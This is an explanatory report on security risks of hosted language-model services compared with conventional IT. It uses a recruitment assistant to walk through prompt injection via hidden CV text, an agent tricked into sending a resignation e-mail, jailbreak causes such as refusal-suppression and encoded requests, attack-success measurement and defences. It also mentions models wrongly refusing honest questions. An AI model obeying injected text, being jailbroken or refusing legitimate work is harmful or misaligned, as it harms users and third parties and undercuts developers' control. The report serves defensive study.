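# Security risks of cloud-hosted generative AI compared with traditional IT

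## What is a cloud-hosted language model service, and who might attack it?

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that produces output by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Few organisations run a large one themselves, because training and running it take specialised chips, data and engineers that most do not have. Instead, they rent access from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which keeps the model on its own servers and provides an interface to it over the internet. The customer's software sends text to the model and receives text back, and the customer pays by the token.

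*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service and identifies some differences from earlier machine-learning services. Customers address the model in ordinary language, so instructions and data arrive through the same channel. The operator has to protect the model from theft and also guard against outsiders using it to attack the operator. Many customers share one running system, which handles their requests together and bills each customer for its own usage.

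The provider runs the model, the developer builds an application on it, and the user uses that application. Their interests differ, and much of what follows depends on who has to trust whom.

### One request through a recruitment assistant

A small software firm might build a recruitment assistant on a commercial model interface. The assistant reads CVs, scores them against a job's requirements, and can send e-mail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a simpler version that only scores CVs. The SQL injection in its title is an older attack on databases.

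A recruiter asks the assistant which of forty applicants suit a bookkeeping post, and tells it to invite the best five to interview. The developer's application first assembles the context, meaning everything the model reads for one response. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to score applicants on certain criteria and write only to people who have applied. It then includes descriptions of the available tools, the recruiter's question, and the text of the CVs. Forty strangers wrote the CVs, which probably make up most of the context by length.

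The application sends all this to the provider's gateway, which checks that the caller has a valid account, enforces rate limits and content policies, and counts tokens for the bill. Behind the gateway, serving software schedules the request on shared chips and processes tokens from several customers in one batch. It also keeps the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, so it can reuse them when a later request has the same opening. The recruitment assistant's system prompt is the same every time, so its results can be reused. Zhou and colleagues note that this sharing and reuse lower the price of the service but also let one customer's requests affect another's.

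The model then produces its output, which may be a list of scores or a request to use a tool. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It outputs a structured request that names the tool and its arguments, in this case an e-mail tool, an address and a message. The developer's code carries out the operation and sends the result back in a new request, together with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model outputs no more tool requests. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider can run the code on its own servers. A model that calls tools over several steps towards a goal is an agent.

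The e-mail therefore goes out under the developer's authority, and the developer's code is the last place an ordinary program could block it. Each round sends the earlier messages again, so a CV from the first round is still in the context when the model writes the invitations.

### Who controls what

Zhou and colleagues divide this path into five layers. *Model supply and customisation* covers the training data, the model itself and any variants that customers have had trained on their own examples. The *inference runtime* is the serving software, including its batches and stored results. *Interface and metering* is the gateway. The provider operates these three layers, and the developer operates the fourth, *context assembly*. The last layer, *output and downstream use*, includes the scores on the recruiter's screen, the e-mails that tools send, and any text that is passed on. In the recruitment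 assistant, responsibility for this layer falls mostly on the developer, whose code sends the e-mails, and the recruiter, who may or may not read the CVs behind the scores.

That division holds for a public interface. A bank or hospital may instead have the model run in an environment it controls or audits. A developer may also buy access through a reseller, and then needs some additional mechanism to tell which model is answering. More rarely, parts of one model run on machines that belong to different parties. A safeguard that assumes one of these arrangements can be useless in another.

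A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. Zhou and colleagues draw five:

- **Client and interface.** Whatever an outside caller can learn or influence passes through here, including the time that a response takes.
- **Tenant and tenant.** The recruitment firm's requests run beside those of companies it has never heard of.
- **Inside the context.** The system prompt should outrank the recruiter's question, and the recruiter's question should outrank anything in a CV.
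- **Customer and provider.** The developer hands over applicants' data and gets back an answer, along with a claim about which model produced it and how many tokens that took.
- **Provider and suppliers.** Training data, ready-made models and software libraries come from elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues observe that the boundary inside the context is the only one with no enforcement point in current models, because the system prompt, question and CV are all tokens in a single sequence.

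### What there is to attack, and six kinds of attacker

Conventional security divides harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can read it. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorised change. Availability means that the service works when people need it. An attacker might breach confidentiality by obtaining the applicants' CVs, integrity by altering a score, or availability by feeding the assistant enormous documents until the month's budget is gone. Access control is the set of rules, enforced by software, that determines what each account may do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can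 exploit or trigger by accident. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability.

Natanzi and Tang keep the three headings but think language models also need others, including safety, fairness and what they call agency control, meaning that the model should not exceed the user's intent or its own permissions when it acts. Zhou and colleagues add a commercial requirement, service integrity, under which the customer should get the model named in the contract and a bill that matches the tokens consumed. A customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a breach of either condition.

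Zhou and colleagues sort adversaries by the access they have and the boundaries they cross. The examples are for the recruitment assistant.

| Adversary | Access | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends text and reads the replies | Client and interface; inside the context | Someone with a login coaxes the assistant into disclosing its system prompt |
| Customisation user | Uploads training examples through the provider's interface | Client and interface | A contractor tunes the scoring model on examples that wear away its refusals |
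| Content injector | Controls documents, web pages, e-mails or tool results that enter the context | Inside the context | An applicant hides an instruction to the model in a CV |
| Side-channel observer | Measures timing on shared servers, or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant and tenant; client and interface | Another customer of the provider times responses to guess what the assistant's prompts contain |
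| Provider or intermediary | Sees all prompts, outputs and settings | Customer and provider | A reseller charges for an expensive model and serves a cheap one |
| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the software that loads them | Provider and suppliers | Someone plants pages on the web that later enter the training data and give the model a hidden flaw |

The rows are not ordered by attacker strength. The side-channel observer sees no content but can watch other customers, while the provider sees everything except what stays on the customer's own machines. One party can also fit several rows. For example, a developer may upload training examples and control the documents that its own application retrieves. Natanzi and Tang classify attackers a little differently. They separate the casual user from one who sends many queries and refines each attempt based on the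 last. They also list the insider with privileged access to logs and settings, whom Zhou and colleagues do not treat separately.

Research covers the table unevenly. Of the 120 studies, 44.2% concentrate on whether the model behaves as its provider and developer intend, while service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 13.3%. The real imbalance is probably larger, because Zhou and colleagues took only a representative sample of the work on behaviour but tried to be comprehensive elsewhere. Each line of research also tends to assume a particular attacker. Work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, work on prompt injection a malicious third party and a harmless user, and work on encrypted computation a provider who wants to read the data. A result from one of these lines is therefore weak evidence about the security of a service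 that faces all three attackers.

### Jailbreak, prompt injection, adversarial input, misuse

Asking who attacks whom keeps these four terms apart fairly well.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its provider's policy forbids. The user is the attacker, and any harm usually falls on people outside the conversation.

In a prompt injection, the model follows untrusted text in its context as if it were an authorised instruction. A user can attempt this directly by typing text meant to override the developer's system prompt. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the application reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the application. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user. In this example, the recruiter could waste time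 on an interview, and if the assistant can send e-mail, the hidden text could also make it send other applicants' CVs to a stranger.

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model err. The idea is older than chatbots and applies to more than text. For example, researchers have altered stop signs so that image classifiers classified them as speed-limit signs. A CV might contain a string of characters that an automated search has found to raise scores, even though a person would not recognise any instruction in it. The same kind of search produces some jailbreaks, so the two categories overlap.

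Misuse is the use of a working model for a harmful purpose, and it may not require any attack on the model. For example, a fraudster might open an ordinary account and have the model write job offers from a company that does not exist. An honest recruiter might make the same request in the same words. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of models' resistance to jailbreaks, makes a related distinction between safety evaluation and jailbreak evaluation. Safety evaluation gives the system an unmodified hazardous request, so a model that complies has not been jailbroken. Jailbreak evaluation measures how much the system's behaviour worsens after an adversarial technique has transformed that request.

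Authors disagree on how to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes the two by objective. Prompt injection hijacks the system's task, while jailbreaking bypasses safety measures to produce forbidden content. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) first considers whether the command comes from an authenticated user. If it does, the attack is a direct injection when the command conflicts with the developer's constraints, and a jailbreak when it seeks something the agent may not do under any circumstances. If the source had no authority to give commands, the attack is an indirect injection. Natanzi and Tang accept that jailbreaking can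 be a subclass of prompt injection or a goal of it.

Hidden text in a CV could make a recruiter's AI assistant write an abusive rejection letter that breaches the provider's policy. This is a jailbreak delivered by injection if attacks are classified by objective, but only an indirect injection if they are classified by source. Classifying by source seems more useful to whoever has to respond, because a provider can reasonably suspend a user who jailbreaks its model, but suspending the recruiter would punish the victim.

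*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most widely used reference. It classifies attacks on generative systems by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. Three of the goals are the conventional ones of compromising availability, integrity and privacy, with privacy replacing confidentiality. The fourth, misuse enablement, is new and means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used. The attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, queries to the model, or resources the model will read, such as web pages. Attacks that the primary user makes by querying the model are called direct prompting attacks. They include jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, in which the user's instructions are combined with more trusted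 ones, such as the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls resources that the model reads, and Vassilev and colleagues note that in many cases the primary user is the one harmed.

This scheme covers four of the six adversaries in the table above reasonably well. Its forms of control don't include those of the neighbour on the shared server or the dishonest provider, partly because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional ones, such as those on the platform a model runs on, to traditional taxonomies. The scheme also leaves out the fraudster with the fake job offers, because misuse enablement involves circumventing a restriction and the fraudster didn't circumvent any.

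### Attack success rate

Most tests in this field report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal. The rate can vary greatly depending on how many tries the attacker gets and who decides what counts as success.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published attack success rates mostly count goals, not individual attempts. A goal is something like one forbidden request, and the experimenter may allow one attempt at it or hundreds. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same input can fail now and succeed later. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

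The number 392 comes from a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Experimenters reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one, but they generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and judged the most promising, while judging only a single response from the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a smaller Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. They submitted 160 supposedly harmful requests unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that makes output very random, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Both figures are inflated because some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked about the subscription model of adult websites). An applicant who submits one CV to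 the recruitment assistant has something like the single-try chance of success, while someone with a login can spend an evening making repeated attempts and has the higher chance that comes with them.

A program usually judges whether an attack succeeded, because there can be thousands of responses to read. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical outputs to eight automatic judges used in earlier papers. For the same 520 responses from a Llama 3 model under one attack, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge; a human annotator using written criteria found 5.0%. The judge with the lowest rate missed fake news and fake reviews, and the one with the highest counted refusals as successes, apparently because they mentioned bombs. These two judges also disagreed about whether the model was more or less vulnerable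 than its predecessor, while the human labels showed little difference between the two models. The annotator was one of the researchers, and Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

A judge that is equally accurate on every model can still be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks succeed on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge mostly misses successful attacks on the first model and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on the second.

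## Which assumptions of conventional IT security fail for language models?

Attack success rates are seldom very useful in conventional security. A given version of a database program, for example, either has a particular flaw or doesn't, and attacks that rely on the flaw stop working once the maker fixes it. Engineers can reason this way because ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, usually responds the same way to the same input, and checks permissions in code whose result doesn't depend on how anyone words a request. These assumptions fail to varying degrees for language models. The separation of instructions from data fails most completely, and that failure causes several of the others.

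### Instructions and data

Suppose the recruitment firm keeps applicants' scores in a database, which its programs query in a language called SQL. A recruiter types a name into a web form, and a program looks up the score. A careless programmer might build the query by gluing the typed text into the middle of a command:

`SELECT score FROM applicants WHERE name = '` + typed text + `'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a quotation mark of their own to end the name early, and the database then treats whatever follows as part of the command. If the extra text adds a condition that is true of every row, the database returns every applicant's score.

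OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, recommends parameterised queries as the main defence. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT score FROM applicants WHERE name = ?`

The program sends the database this command first and the typed text afterwards, as a value. By then the database has already parsed the command, so the value can't change what the command does. If an attacker types SQL, the database searches for an applicant with that text as their name.

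The defence doesn't need to recognise an attack to work. It has gaps, because a placeholder can't stand for a table name, a column name or a sort order. OWASP tells programmers to choose those from values fixed in the code. The defence also works only where programmers use it. OWASP still describes SQL injection flaws as very common, while David C considers them rare in websites now, after a peak around 2010 and a decade of breaches. Neither gives a count, but both recommend the same remedy.

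The recruitment assistant has no placeholder for a CV, which reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) trace how a model processes such a sequence. The model first looks up each token in a table to convert it into a vector, a long list of numbers. A token gets the same vector whether the developer or an applicant wrote it. A mechanism called attention then computes new vectors as weighted sums over the text so far. When the model is about to output a score or a request for the e-mail tool, that sum combines parts from the system prompt and the CVs, using the same arithmetic for both.

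Providers put markers between the system prompt, the user's message and tool results, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens too, and they influence the output only through a tendency the model learned in training. Willison (2025) quotes an essay in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan object that attackers can include their own markers or claim priority for their text.

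A complete separation of instructions from data would also make the assistant less useful. A recruiter may well ask it to score applicants by the method in an attached memo, and an assistant that treated the memo as inert text could not do this. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions written in human language, and that they will follow instructions from any source.

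Pant and colleagues try to prove that no model of this design can guarantee that its decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool, depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and not on its encoding. They consider someone who sees one internal vector and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability ½(1 − *TV*). *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors, and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap at all. With *TV* at 0.98, the guesser is wrong 1% of the time. They combine this result with the fact that attention applies the same arithmetic to both kinds of text, and that finite training can't cover the infinite number of ways to encode a text.

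The proof probably matters less in practice than its conclusion suggests. The overlap is obvious for the first vectors, which come straight from the table. For the later vectors that drive decisions, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and cite successful attacks as supporting evidence. They also require two encodings of the same text to lead to exactly the same probabilities, so a difference of one in a million counts as a failure. Developers can't use the proof to work out how often attacks will succeed, and Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work better than others.

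Conventional computing had a similar problem with buffer overflows. Computers hold programs and data in the same memory, and in a buffer overflow an attacker supplies data that ends up running as code. Pant and colleagues estimate that containing these attacks took roughly three decades and many layers of defence, including processors that block the execution of memory marked as data and programming languages that rule out the underlying error. Hardware can block this step because a processor executes an instruction at a definite moment, but a language model has no comparable step to block, because reading a CV and being influenced by it are the same computation.

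Pant and colleagues mention other designs that might avoid the problem: models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose attention mechanism keeps untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, and ordinary programs outside the model that allow or block tool calls. A developer who rents a model can add only the outside program.

### The confused deputy

David C thinks prompt injection is more like an older idea, the confused deputy, than like SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

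Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

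Hardy argued that the obvious fixes were flawed, since checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and could not specify which one a particular write should use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but this complicated the system, and some applications soon needed more than two settings.

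Hardy's remedy was to replace file names, which anyone could type, with capabilities, which identify a file and also carry permission to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler has a separate one for the statistics file. The compiler can therefore no longer use its own permission when writing to a file the customer chose.

Like the compiler, the recruitment assistant has a permission that the person supplying its input lacks, in this case to send e-mail in the firm's name. Hidden text in a CV may therefore get it to send a message for the applicant's benefit. David C calls models "inherently confusable" because he thinks nobody can remove the confusion as capabilities did at Tymshare. The compiler's code was fixed, and each instruction to write a file had a known purpose, so programmers could attach the right capability to it. A model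 with two capabilities would still have to choose between them, and text in a CV can influence the choice.

Capabilities can still limit the damage. If the e-mail tool accepts only addresses on the shortlist, a manipulated assistant can't e-mail anyone else, though it can still send the wrong message to someone on the list. David C's advice is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

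### Patching and retraining

A security team that receives a report of SQL injection can repeat the attack, find and fix the code responsible, and confirm that the attack now fails. With a language model, even repeating the attack is difficult. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an e-mail attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing, so someone who tried it once could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

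Even if the provider makes the model's choice of tokens less random, small changes in wording or in the surrounding documents can change the output, so a test with one CV is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next. Conventional programs also have intermittent faults, for instance when two processes compete for the same file, but engineers treat those as defects to remove.

There is also no line of code to fix when a model obeys instructions in a CV. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes something close to a patch for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a separate model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes a malicious text, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise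 the text, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent further, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed.

In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted e-mail led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that, after the update, the agent caught the attempt and asked the user how to proceed.

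A good code patch removes one flaw without changing the rest of the program, whereas retraining changes many of a model's parameters at once. Retraining can make a family of attacks less likely to succeed, including some that nobody has tried yet, but it may also change behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and aims to keep making attacks harder.

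The software around a model can still be patched in the ordinary way. In October 2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing of vulnerabilities, recorded a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run under other users' names. The fault was in the code that assembled the agent's context, and GitLab fixed it in three releases.

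A flaw in Kiro Web, a coding service hosted by Amazon Web Services, depended partly on the model. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, crafted content could run commands in a subscriber's development environment when the agent used certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2. Amazon fixed the flaw centrally, so customers didn't have to do anything. This is an advantage of hosted services, since customers often take months to install conventional patches. But the record identifies the repaired service only by a date, so customers have no numbered version to install or inspect.

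### Lists of bad inputs

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies prompt injection as "improper neutralization" of input. The catalogue uses the same phrase for older attacks that inject operating-system commands. Neutralising input normally means finding the characters that have a special meaning, such as the quotation mark in SQL, and making them harmless. OWASP strongly discourages relying on this even for SQL, because the details vary between databases and the method can't guarantee protection.

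English has no special characters that separate instructions from data, so any sentence might act as an instruction. Harmless text can also resemble one. An honest applicant, for example, might write "I told staff to disregard the previous procedure". MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as a fault in how a product constructs its prompts, which implies that constructing them better would fix it, but David C thinks no construction can.

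He is also wary of filters that look for known malicious phrases, since attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Natanzi and Tang add that attackers can change the language, script or formatting without changing the meaning. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this problem to the American telephone network of the 1960s, where people made free calls by playing the tones that controlled the exchange. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but new tricks kept working because voices and commands used the same line. Some companies sell a second model that screens text before it reaches the agent. OpenAI reports that such screening usually misses well-developed attacks, because the screening model has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

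Conventional security has this difficulty too, and antivirus companies have chased new variants of old malware for decades. But the author of an ordinary program can often define what is allowed instead of listing what is forbidden. A sort order is either ascending or descending, so OWASP suggests converting it to a yes-or-no value before it reaches the query. The recruitment firm can restrict the choice of vacancy or the start date in the same way, but not the covering letter, because applicants have to be free to write it in their own words.

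### Permission and refusal

If a web form's database account has permission to read scores but not salaries, the database rejects any request for salaries, however it is worded. In a recruitment assistant built on a language model, the rule against writing to anyone but applicants is a sentence in the system prompt. The model has to apply that rule while processing text from people who may want it broken.

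The developer can move this rule into code by checking each address against the list of applicants before sending anything. Rules that call for judgement, such as an instruction to score people only on relevant experience, are harder to move, and the firm wanted a model because it needed that judgement. Secrets are simpler to handle because developers can keep them out of the system prompt, as Natanzi and Tang advise, on the assumption that outsiders may recover it. They also note that access rules on a document store don't protect a secret that someone has put in the prompt.

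A model provider wants its model to refuse some requests from customers with valid, paid accounts because of what the answer would contain. This requirement has no close counterpart in a database, which returns whatever the account has permission to read, regardless of how the reader plans to use it. Refusal is therefore a security property that the service is supposed to maintain while people try to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly apply their misuse category only to generative systems, not to predictive ones such as image classifiers.

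Pant and colleagues suggest that a refusal should depend on what the user is asking for, not on how the user has encoded the request. The model therefore has to interpret the request, which a database permission does not require. To refuse consistently, it has to reach the same decision when someone translates the request or spreads it over ten messages. It will sometimes answer requests it should refuse and refuse requests it should answer. For example, it may refuse a recruiter's honest question about criminal-record checks.

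Some conventional software also refuses requests from legitimate users. Banks block suspicious payments from valid accounts, and some photo-editing programs won't open images of banknotes. But the banknote check looks for a known design, while a model's policy covers anything people can ask for in words.

### What carries over unchanged

Much of a hosted model service is ordinary software and is vulnerable to ordinary attacks. Someone with a recruiter's stolen password can read the CVs without manipulating the model, and someone with the developer's key to the provider's interface can run up the bill. Vassilev and colleagues note that the effect of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. Natanzi and Tang list deployment faults, including exposed servers, badly configured logs and insecure updates, and also warn about vulnerable software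 libraries. Any web service could have these problems.

Excessive privileges are another old fault that a model makes more dangerous. OWASP recommends giving each application its own database account with as few permissions as possible. A login page, for example, has to read the table of users but never has to change it. The same reasoning applies to an assistant's tools. Natanzi and Tang observe that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

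Firms need logs for the same reasons as in conventional IT, but with a language model there is more to record. David C suggests that firms consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. In the recruitment firm, these logs would contain the applicants' CVs and need as much protection as the originals.

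Natanzi and Tang note that SQL injection can return in a new form when a model turns plain-language questions into database queries. Parameterised queries protect a database because a programmer writes the command in advance. If the model writes the command, text it reads, such as a CV, may influence the command itself, and the database receives a valid query. The permissions of the database account then determine how much harm that query can do.

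### Social engineering and the case for training

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into giving up information or access. OpenAI bases this view on how attacks have changed. It says early models often obeyed blunt commands planted in web pages, but as models improved, attackers moved to plausible business e-mails with requests that might well be genuine.

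OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer uses software to limit refunds. On this view, an agent needs similar limits. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would.

The Decoder calls the comparison between prompt injection and phishing misleading because phishing exploits human inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI ought to fix. It also says the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, which is a fair objection, since users can't retrain the model. The criticism is weaker when applied to OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI's limits on what a deceived agent can do are close to what David C recommends.

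In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a customer who asks a drive-through worker for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows what the job involves, has some sense of whom to trust, and can stop and ask a manager. A model has only the text it is given, and its training favours giving an answer over expressing doubt. People can be manipulated too, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

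Some attacks on models, however, would not work on a human clerk. Pant and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless strings to harmful requests made several models comply with requests they had refused. Thousands of applications can also run on the same model, so an attack that works on one may work on many, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next. The analogy with a clerk is a good guide to limiting an agent's powers, but it only partly explains why the attacks work.

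The case that training will make prompt injection manageable grew stronger in 2026. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still considers prevention impossible in general. But he cites a test in which an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection.

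The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result required two safeguards outside the model, one that scans incoming data and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. The result is therefore better evidence for layered defences than for training alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

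Low rates don't contradict Pant and colleagues, who deny only that anyone can guarantee a rate of zero. Schneier and Raghavan say that nobody yet knows how much of the problem is inherent in how models work and how much comes from deficiencies in training. Whether the remaining risk is manageable depends on the application. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, about 20 of 10,000 hostile documents would succeed. The recruitment firm could probably tolerate 20 undeserved interviews, but 20 disclosures of applicants' CVs would be much worse because the firm couldn't undo them.

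### Differences, similarities and consequences for defenders

| Area | What differs with a hosted model | What is the same | What follows for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data | Both form one token sequence, with no equivalent of a placeholder | Untrusted input can change what a program does | Assume that any text in the context may influence the output |
| Borrowed authority | Untrusted text can influence which permission the model uses | Attackers look for programs with more authority than they have | Give each tool the narrowest permissions that the task allows |
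| Testing | An attack can fail once and succeed later | Tests cover only what testers think to try | Repeat each test and report the number of attempts |
| Repair | Retraining lowers a rate and may change other behaviour | Code around the model takes ordinary patches | Patch the code, and test again whenever the model changes |
| Filtering | Free text has endless rephrasings and no complete list of allowed values | Lists of known attacks lag behind attackers | Use fixed values where possible, and don't rely on a filter alone |
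| Permissions | The model applies some rules itself, as it reads untrusted text | Code can enforce a permission however someone words the request | Move every rule that code can check into code |
| Refusal | The model should decline some requests from valid, paying accounts | People can misuse legitimate access | Count wrongly refused requests as well as wrongly answered ones |
| Accounts and infrastructure | Logs may hold whole conversations and documents | Stolen passwords, exposed servers and outdated libraries still let attackers in | Keep up ordinary security work, and protect the logs |

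## Why do jailbreaks and adversarial inputs work?

A model's refusals are less dependable than database permissions, which apply no matter how someone words a request. Refusals come from training, which can only make them more or less likely.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Suppose a fraudster with a login asks the recruitment assistant to write job offers from a company that doesn't exist. The model can do this easily because the collection contains many job offers, and pretraining gives it no tendency to refuse.

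The provider then trains the model to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the usual method as further training on human preferences and on feedback from other models. Raters compare answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. For the fake job offers, the preferred answer is a refusal.

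For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited, this stage tried to maximise roughly the following quantity:

*reward* − β × *drift* + γ × *prediction*

The reward is an estimate of how highly raters would score an answer. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and prediction measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. β and γ set the weights of these two terms. The terms keep the model fluent, but Wei and colleagues point out that they also make safety training a compromise. A change that strengthens refusals increases the reward, but it may lose more on the other two terms than it gains.

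A model trained to refuse harmful requests is very likely to begin its reply to one with the words that usually open a refusal, but other openings remain possible. Everything in the context affects the odds, including text the attacker wrote. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under attack.

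Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer, because pretraining strongly favours continuing an answer over abruptly reversing it. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* traces part of the problem to direct preference optimisation, a common training method that is poorly suited to teaching refusal. The proposed replacement also trains models to refuse after part of an unsafe answer has already appeared, which made them considerably harder to jailbreak.

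### Competing goals and uneven coverage

Wei and colleagues propose two causes of jailbreaks. One, which they call *competing objectives*, is that a model's training to be helpful and to produce likely text can conflict with its training to be safe. For example, an attacker might add harmless-looking conditions about the form of the answer that an ordinary refusal would break. The model's training then favours both meeting those conditions and refusing, but the model can't do both.

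Researchers tested whether GPT-4 would answer harmful requests more often if the prompt ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. They used 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the requests when they were unaltered and 25% when these instructions were added. When the instructions were reversed to encourage the wording of a refusal, it gave no on-topic answers. The extra text therefore mattered because of what it asked for, not just because it made the prompt longer or stranger.

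The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. The fraudster might use a rare language or an encoding. Wei and colleagues put the 32 requests into a common encoding and sent them to two OpenAI models. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply to 91% of them, mostly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34%, so its greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

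Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem of jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what training optimises, which doesn't change with size, and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't detect harmful content in a message it can't decode.

Training against known attacks gives only limited protection. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the experiment, and even refused a harmless request presented the same way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attack methods worked.

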